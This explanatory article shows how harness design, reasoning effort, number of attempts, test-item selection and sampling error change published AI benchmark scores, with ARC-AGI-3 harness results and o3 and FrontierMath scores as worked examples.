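# Why benchmark scores of AI reasoning are hard to interpret without the testing method behind them

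## What does a benchmark score of reasoning ability report?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and usually report the results as percentages. Some benchmarks test knowledge or programming skill, while others test abstract reasoning, the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from a little evidence. The best-known abstract reasoning benchmark is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize). ARC Prize has observed that companies like to announce their ARC-AGI scores at product launches. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included such scores in their model documentation in 2025.

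A typical news story might report that a model scored 85% on an abstract reasoning test, more than most people. To understand what the 85% means, readers need to know how the testers obtained it.

### The parts of a test

Each question, puzzle or game in a benchmark is an item. The model receives the item in a prompt, along with any instructions the tester adds. The harness is the software around the model during a test. It sends the items, controls what the model remembers and which tools it has, and collects the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this software into a part that runs and marks the test and a part that lets a model act over many steps. It adds that testing an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions, means testing the harness and the model together.

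Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. Higher effort generally improves results and costs more, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI.

Benchmarks often have several sets of items. Anyone can read the public set, including people who assemble training data. Only the testers and a few trusted parties can see the private set. The semi-private set is also unpublished, but testers run commercial models on it, which sends the items to the developers' servers. ARC Prize requires those developers to retain none of the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time, which is why the set is called semi-private.

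Accuracy, the most common score, is the proportion of items that the model answered correctly. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 items, so an accuracy of 85% there means 102 right answers. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two ways to read this figure. It can describe performance on these 120 items, or it can estimate performance on all the similar items that somebody might have written. Most readers of a headline want the estimate, which is more uncertain because a different 120 items would have given a somewhat different result.

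### What the items look like

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938 to test abstract reasoning in people, are still the usual model for abstract reasoning tests. A typical item is a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing. For example, the top row might show one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a gap. The test-taker picks the answer, three triangles, from six or eight printed options, so blind guessing succeeds about once in six or eight tries.

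In ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test-takers draw each answer instead of choosing from options. An item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically two to five, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Random guesses almost never work, since even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways. The items require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. In an easy item, the rule might be that objects fall, so coloured shapes that float in the first grid of each pair rest on the bottom edge in the second.

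ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format and combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, some coloured rectangles and other shapes have holes. Each shape with holes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The test-taker isn't told this rule, which applies only to this puzzle.

With ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation moved from puzzles to games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Each game has a series of levels, starting with an easy one. There are no instructions, and ARC Prize tells human players on the start screen that they must play to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Models get about as little instruction. The model's prompt in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) begins, "You are playing a game.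 Your goal is to win." After each action, the model receives a text version of the new grid and the level number, but it never sees its score, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

ARC Prize gives programmers a sample game that shows the principle but is too simple to be a real test item. The first level is a small grid with one coloured block. Pressing keys or clicking an empty cell does nothing, but clicking the block makes it vanish and brings up the next level, which has four blocks. By the fifth level there are 64. The player isn't told that the goal is to clear the board and can learn this only by clicking. One of the real games, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

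A game lasts many moves, so the harness determines what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and labels each result with the one it used. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the developer's own software condenses long histories. The choice of harness can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

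In ARC-AGI-3, the percentage depends on how many actions the model takes as well as how many levels it completes. For each completed level, the testers divide the number of actions that people needed by the number that the model needed, and square the result. They average these results over the levels of each game, giving later levels more weight, and then average over games. If Model X completed every level but always took about 8.5% more actions than the human baseline, it would score (1/1.085)², or about 85%. On ARC-AGI-2, a score of 85% would mean that it failed 18 of 120 puzzles.

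### One item, from the file to the percentage

NAAIMES uses the term "evaluation protocol" for all the procedures in a test, from selecting items to scoring answers. The puzzle with the holes can show how many decisions these procedures involve.

The tester first chooses which set to draw the items from. The sets differ in difficulty, and which one is harder varies by benchmark. ARC Prize expects scores on the public items to be higher than on the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but lower in ARC-AGI-3, although its April 2026 paper described the public games as easier. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize treats a gap of up to ten percentage points as good agreement, so a score of 85% on the public items is compatible with 75% on the semi-private ones.

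The puzzle is stored in a file as grids of whole numbers, each standing for a colour, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. To turn it into a prompt, the tester must decide whether to send numbers or a picture, whether to explain the colour code, and whether to name the benchmark. ARC Prize neither explains the code nor names the benchmark. Such choices vary even on tests that seem to leave little to decide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compared four widely used programs for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four possible answers each. All four programs wrap the questions in different words, and only two ask the model to think step by step. Their default temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each word, ranges from 0 to 1.

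The tester also sets the reasoning effort and the maximum length of the reply, and decides whether the model may run code or search the web. ARC Prize leaves such tools off unless it states otherwise, and it avoids web search in particular because a search could expose semi-private test items online. In the games, under the rules of April 2026, the testers also stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

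The prompt now goes to the model, which may run on the developer's computers or on those of another company that rents out access. The two do not always deliver the same quality. Some replies arrive cut short. Others never arrive, and the tester must decide whether to try again, mark the item wrong or drop it from the count. In an experiment on access companies, Epoch AI allowed three retries and then counted an error as a wrong answer, but it normally resolves all errors before publishing its regular results. OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in a programming benchmark because of technical trouble with the rest.

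If the reply arrives intact, a program must find the answer grid in the text and compare it with the stored solution. The answer counts only if every cell matches. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each answer grid, and one correct attempt is enough. Some puzzles ask for more than one answer grid. Of the puzzles that the foundation tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 29% asked for two. A model that gets only one of the two right receives half credit or none, depending on the marking rule.

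At the end, the tester averages the results over the items, and perhaps over several runs of the whole test. ARC Prize uses a single run, while Epoch AI says 8 to 32 runs are usual for GPQA-Diamond. Last, the tester decides which average to publish. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, one model can appear as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort, but a press release would give only one of these scores.

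### The claim about Model X with its blanks

Written out in full, a claim of this kind has the following form, where *s* stands for the score:

A benchmark score is the result of running a particular model version in a particular harness, with a set budget, on a particular set of items, and marking its answers by a particular rule. A comparison with people should also state who was tested, under what conditions, how their scores were distributed, and what share of them scored below the model.

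A reader of the headline can fill in *s* = 85% and nothing else. "Model X" is a product name, and one name often covers several versions. "An abstract reasoning test" could be any of the tests above. "More than most people" puts the last share somewhere above one half, of a group that the reader cannot identify. Here are two ways to fill the blanks, both invented and both true to the headline:

| Blank | One possibility | Another possibility |
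|---|---|---|
| Version | The model on sale to the public | An unreleased preview |
| Harness | The same minimal software for every model | Software written for this benchmark |
| Budget | Medium effort, one attempt per puzzle | Highest effort, ten attempts per puzzle |
| Items | 120 semi-private puzzles | 400 public puzzles |
| Marking rule | Every answer grid in the puzzle must be right | One right attempt in ten is enough |
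| People | 400 members of the public | 20 online workers |
| Conditions | 90 minutes, with a bonus for each solution | 10 minutes, for a flat fee |
| Distribution | Median of 68% | Median of 82% |
| Share below 85% | 78% | 55% |

The first column would describe a strong result. The second would be hard to interpret, because the model had ten attempts at public puzzles that could have been in its training data, and its score was compared with those of 20 people who were in a hurry.

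The form requires a distribution of human scores because an average doesn't show whether a model beat most people. If five people out of ten score 100% and the other five score 40%, their average is 70%. A model that scores 85% is then well above the human average but has beaten only half of the people. Data on human performance on ARC-AGI come from the foundation's own paid volunteers and a few outside studies, so "most people" can refer to different groups in different comparisons.

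NAAIMES warns that a poor set-up can overestimate or underestimate a model, so details missing from a report may hide an error in either direction. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same items that they later use for the final score will tend to get a figure that is too high, a mistake that the guide counts among the most common and consequential. A model with web access can also score too high by finding the answers online. A score can be too low if a limit on the length of replies cuts the model off before it reaches its answer, or if testers count server errors as wrong answers. Sometimes the tester does not know which setting applied. When Epoch AI ran one open model at three levels of reasoning effort through an intermediary, one company providing access to the model never received the setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels there. Anyone who had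 run only the "high" level through that company would have published the score under the wrong label.

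## How much do the prompt and the surrounding software change the score?

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on the same semi-private games. The main difference between the two setups was how much the model could remember from one move to the next.

### What the model remembers between moves

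A reasoning model writes a long train of thought before it replies, and developers usually hide this text from users and testers. In a game, it does this before every move. By the tenth move, it may have worked out what each control does, ruled out several wrong guesses about the goal and planned the next five moves.

The Standard harness discards all of that hidden reasoning after each move. Before the next move, the model sees a record of earlier moves and any notes it wrote in its visible reply, and it has to work out the rest again. Astra wrote very compact notes. In a game code-named s5i5, one note read "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", which listed the points to click for three operations. In another game, Astra noted the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

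The Provider Adapter gives the model its earlier reasoning back with each new request, although ARC Prize still can't read that reasoning. Developers use the term "compaction" for summarising long conversations.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap in points |
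|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, because Astra did best at max effort with the Standard harness and at high effort with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its scores are the highest at any effort level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That figure matches the run at max effort.

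With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best Standard score. At that setting the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to carry over, so the Provider Adapter's handling of long histories may explain much of the gain. We can't tell from the table, because ARC Prize switched on both features together.

With either harness, the cheapest run was at max effort and the most expensive was with no reasoning, although more reasoning effort usually costs more. A likely explanation is that a model that plays badly makes more moves, and each move is another paid request. The Provider Adapter was 34% to 60% cheaper at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure and bill text) with the Provider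 Adapter.

Oddly, the table shows that with the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run of each test, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### How OpenAI traced low scores to two settings

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026 with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled the company because Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff read some of Sol's attempts and saw that it reasoned at length before each action and made little progress.

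They blamed two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. In a game of a hundred moves, the harness would delete the early moves in which Sol had tried out the controls.

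OpenAI then rebuilt the harness around its Responses API, the newer of two interfaces that let outside programs use its models. The new harness sent the ID of the previous reply with each request, which restored the earlier reasoning. Sol then spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI also had the harness summarise old messages instead of deleting them.

On the 25 public games, the two changes together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels with the new harness.

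OpenAI tested its own model on public games and had an interest in finding settings that helped. ARC Prize's later results for Astra are stronger evidence because they come from an outside tester that used unpublished games.

### Comparisons that mix harnesses

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement lists Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

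Many news outlets repeated the two numbers without the footnote, including TNW, which later published a correction. With the Standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, and the improvement shrinks from 92.1 points to 54.9, which is still very large for two models released two months apart. The other 37.2 points came from changing the harness for one of the models. Comparing both models with the Provider Adapter would be just as fair, but it would require a score for Sol on the semi-private games. The nearest figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the public games.

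The same mixture appears on the foundation's own website. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%.

An earlier comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores used different games and harnesses for the two models. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's model. Days later, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol. Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games with the official harness, while Sol was tested on the public games with OpenAI's harness.

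The choice of games could matter as much as the harness here. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If OpenAI's settings had helped in the same proportion on both sets, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, and Opus 5 could have done better too. ARC Prize had a short testing window and ran it on these games only at high effort, not max. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

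### Changes in the ranking

If a better harness added the same number of points to every model, readers could still trust the order of models on a leaderboard. The results from late 2026 suggest that they can't. Hamza Faisal, a technology journalist, reported scores with the Standard harness for three leading models. The table below sets these figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, beside the scores in ARC Prize's list:

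| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's list | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Faisal attributes the higher scores of the OpenAI and Google models to the Provider Adapter. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score is far above its Standard score, so it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter too.

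GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the list, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness. The change is even larger for Gemini 4 Argon, which is a quarter of a point behind Claude Fable 5.2 in the list but more than 31 points behind with the Standard harness.

The scores in the list are so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the three models. The Standard harness gives a wider spread of scores, but those scores partly reflect how well each model writes notes for itself. Developers have had less reason to train that skill in models that normally get their reasoning back. This might explain why the gap is so much wider for some models than for others, but nobody has tested this.

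### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants every test-taker, human or AI, to go through the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. It therefore uses the same minimal interface for every model, which provides all the information needed to solve a game without prescribing what the model writes down. ARC Prize believes a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

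The foundation also worries about harnesses that contain their programmers' ideas about how to solve a task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* summarises the argument from the paper that introduced the benchmark: the score should reflect the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for one task. The paper supports this concern with tests run with Duke University, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

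OpenAI answers that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, and they work this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it was not trained for and few customers will encounter. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced another surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

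The Duke result doesn't count against OpenAI's position, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction in July when, according to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He granted that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also said the official harness may have favoured Anthropic, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features of Anthropic's.

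Testing a model "as deployed" is also difficult. OpenAI notes that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, and that results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the instructions and tools differ. The product also keeps changing. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier messages instead of repeatedly compressing them into one summary, which is called compaction. Once this feature becomes the default, a test with compaction will no longer match how Codex works. According to TNW, OpenAI raised Sol's published score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% after the launch by using a level of reasoning effort that it does not sell.

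The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and part of what it tests is how well they choose what to remember. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. Someone choosing a model for long tasks will usually care more about the Provider Adapter score, as long as they can use the same features.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that lets the model write and run programs. For tu93, the maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people in its human tests couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad.

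### Other tests and other ways of reaching a model

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because its games are long and a player must learn from every move. The effect is smaller but still considerable on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It concluded that the harness affects the score more than any other choice in setting up this kind of test. Weaker models are especially sensitive to the harness.

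Sometimes the tester keeps the harness and changes only the interface to the model. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions format, which many companies have copied. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which the tested model has to help a customer played by a second AI model. Many testers like the older format because it works with almost every model. These figures suggest that using it can lower a score, though both companies were measuring the benefit of their own software.

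With open models, which anyone may download and run, the tester must also choose a company to run the model. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, using different companies and averaging four runs each time. Every model's score varied with the company. Some companies refused requests when too many arrived at once, and a few limited replies to a shorter length than they advertised. The length limit matters for reasoning models because their hidden reasoning counts towards it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer these questions properly, and some companies don't allow that many.

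Such faults were more common with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established model Qwen3. Companies tend to fix them in the weeks after a release, but independent testers want to publish results as soon as a model comes out, so they often test it when the service is least reliable.

### The wording of the prompt

Researchers once worried more about the prompt than about the surrounding software. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes in format, such as different spacing or punctuation between parts of a prompt, could greatly change the accuracy of the open models of the time. In December of that year, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had outperformed human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The result depended on a prompting method in which the model reasoned its way to many separate answers for each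 question, and the testers took the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed.

Wording seems to matter much less for current reasoning models on simple questions. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That difference is only 12 of 198 questions, which is not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI changed nothing. The experiment covered one model on one short test. Wording is unlikely to have a large effect in that setting, but the experiment could have missed an effect of two or three points.

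A shift of two or three points can change a ranking. For FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the conventions of the existing code and aim for clean code that is ready to merge. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that these instructions are similar to those it uses in Codex, and says it did not optimise the prompt for the test. On the main part of FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Astra 53.3%. If different wording had raised Astra's score by half a point, it would have ranked first of the three instead of last.

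In a long task, a prompt can also influence what the model does at every step. ARC Prize reworded the standard prompt for ARC-AGI-3 to explicitly invite models to write down information for later moves, and to make clear that the harness would carry out the last action they mentioned. A model that did not leave itself notes under the old prompt would have played each move with little memory of its earlier thinking. Six models had already been tested with the old wording. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation would not retest them because of the estimated $40,000 cost. Their scores and those of later models therefore come from different prompts, although all were tested with the official harness.

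## How much do the number of attempts and plain chance affect the score?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a puzzle in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same prompt and harness. A tester can run it once or a thousand times on each puzzle, and can turn the answers into a percentage in several ways.

### Four ways to count the attempts

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of right answers when the model gets one try at each item. If the tester repeats the whole test, pass@1 is the average over the runs.

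With pass@k, the model gets k tries at each item, and one right answer is enough. With pass^k, all k answers must be right. With majority voting, only the most common of the model's several answers counts.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any item, and its attempts are independent. It fails four times in a row with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so its pass@4 is 99.99%. It succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so its pass^4 is 65.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other models and adds a vote among five answers, which is correct if at least three of them are right.

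| Chance of a right answer per attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.0% | 0.8% | 16.3% |
| 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% | 68.3% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 99.1% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 99.97% |

Voting helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong. It works better than the table suggests on puzzles with many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and the right one can win with two votes out of five.

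Choosing the most common answer by vote doesn't require knowing the correct one. To benefit from pass@k, however, someone has to recognise which attempt is right. That is realistic for a computer program that comes with tests, but not for a question whose answer nobody can check. For work that runs unsupervised, pass^k is more useful.

ARC-AGI allows two attempts per answer grid, which is a form of pass@2. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each attempt would score 84% under this rule if its attempts were independent.

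Attempts at the same item are not independent in this way, because some items are harder than others. A model that always solves 90 of 100 items and never solves the other ten has a pass@1, a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 90%. Real models fall between this case and full independence. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI concluded that a hundred more runs would not uncover many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. Even after pooling more than 120 runs of various models, it expected the share of problems solved at least once to level off below 70%. Newer models have since raised this 2025 ceiling.

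### Easy questions, asked again and again

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark designed to show the gap between pass@k and pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people would find easy, some with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture's foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

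The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, which takes sixteen right answers.

The team tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter family pass^4, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). All five reached 100% on the lenient counterpart, family pass@4, so OpenAI could truthfully advertise its model's result as either 100% or 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6% on the strict measure, about 80 points below its lenient score.

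If a top model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all sixteen right in only 61% of the families. The actual average was 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families that a model finds difficult. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual problems than with text.

These failure rates probably overstate how often models fail on simple questions in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also selected for questions on which a failure would look absurd.

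### What 1,024 samples did for o3

A well-known example of the effect of extra attempts comes from December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction, the testers used two levels of computing, which differed in the number of samples per puzzle. A sample is one complete train of thought with an answer at the end. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on the same 100 semi-private puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

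| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Listed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

On the semi-private puzzles, each sample took about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so the expensive run gave the model more attempts but no more thinking in each one.

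ARC-AGI accepts only two attempts per answer grid, so the 87.5% is not a pass@1,024 score. The system had to choose among its samples without seeing the solution. ARC Prize doesn't explain how it chose, but the system probably used some form of majority voting. With the extra samples, it solved about 12 more puzzles for an additional $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

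The dollar figures are less reliable than they look, so token counts are a safer way to compare budgets. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) that the run with 6 samples on the public puzzles had cost $6,677. ARC Prize now lists the same run at ten times that amount. The preview never had a retail price, so ARC Prize applied the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, in March 2025, and then that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. At the o3-pro price, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, so the table seems to have kept the older price for this one run.

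OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. The released model had less computing power, could also process images, and had extra training for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, it had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

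At high effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have made the score about 30%. At medium effort, seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised the score from 53% to 57%.

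Someone who read about the 87.5% score in December and bought access to o3 in April therefore got a model whose best complete result was 53%. ARC-AGI-1 is now mainly of historical interest, since ARC Prize already described it as close to saturated in December 2024.

### The same model on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced in December 2024 that o3 could solve 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI had developed this benchmark with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

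The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower bound that matched the score Epoch AI later found, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, but the public remembered the higher number. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI had also used a newer release of the benchmark. Several of these explanations could be true together, and the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

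*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a similar, earlier gap for the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI's figure was for first attempts with a Python tool, so it was not a pass@k score. Epoch AI gave much the same possible reasons for the gap and added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

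Leading models have since scored far higher than all these figures. A revised version of the benchmark with 338 problems came out in June 2026, after Epoch AI found errors in many of the old problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model may now use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python code. Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

### The standard error

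Suppose that a tester gives a model one attempt per item and reports everything about the set-up. The score still depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items, and estimating how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error:

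SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many sets of items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

A score of 85% on 120 items has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/120) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of 85% plus or minus 6.4 points.

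| Score | Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 7.3 points | ±14.3 points |
| 85% | 120 | 3.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| 10% | 300 | 1.7 points | ±3.4 points |
| 85% | 1,225 | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points |

Model X from the headline scored 85% on the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 91%. The testers would need four times as many puzzles to halve that range.

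The formula also helps to interpret the FrontierMath results. The gap between 25% and 10% is far too wide to be due to chance on a test of about 300 problems, so it must have come from differences in the model, the set-up or the problems. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came third in Epoch AI's results of spring 2025, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini. But o3-mini's 11% and o3's 10% differ by only about three problems, and a gap that small gives no reason to think that o3-mini was better.

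### Related items

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. Several questions may refer to the same text, or problems may be variants of one template. A model that understands the text will probably answer all the questions about it correctly, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which accounts for these groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, this tripled the standard error.

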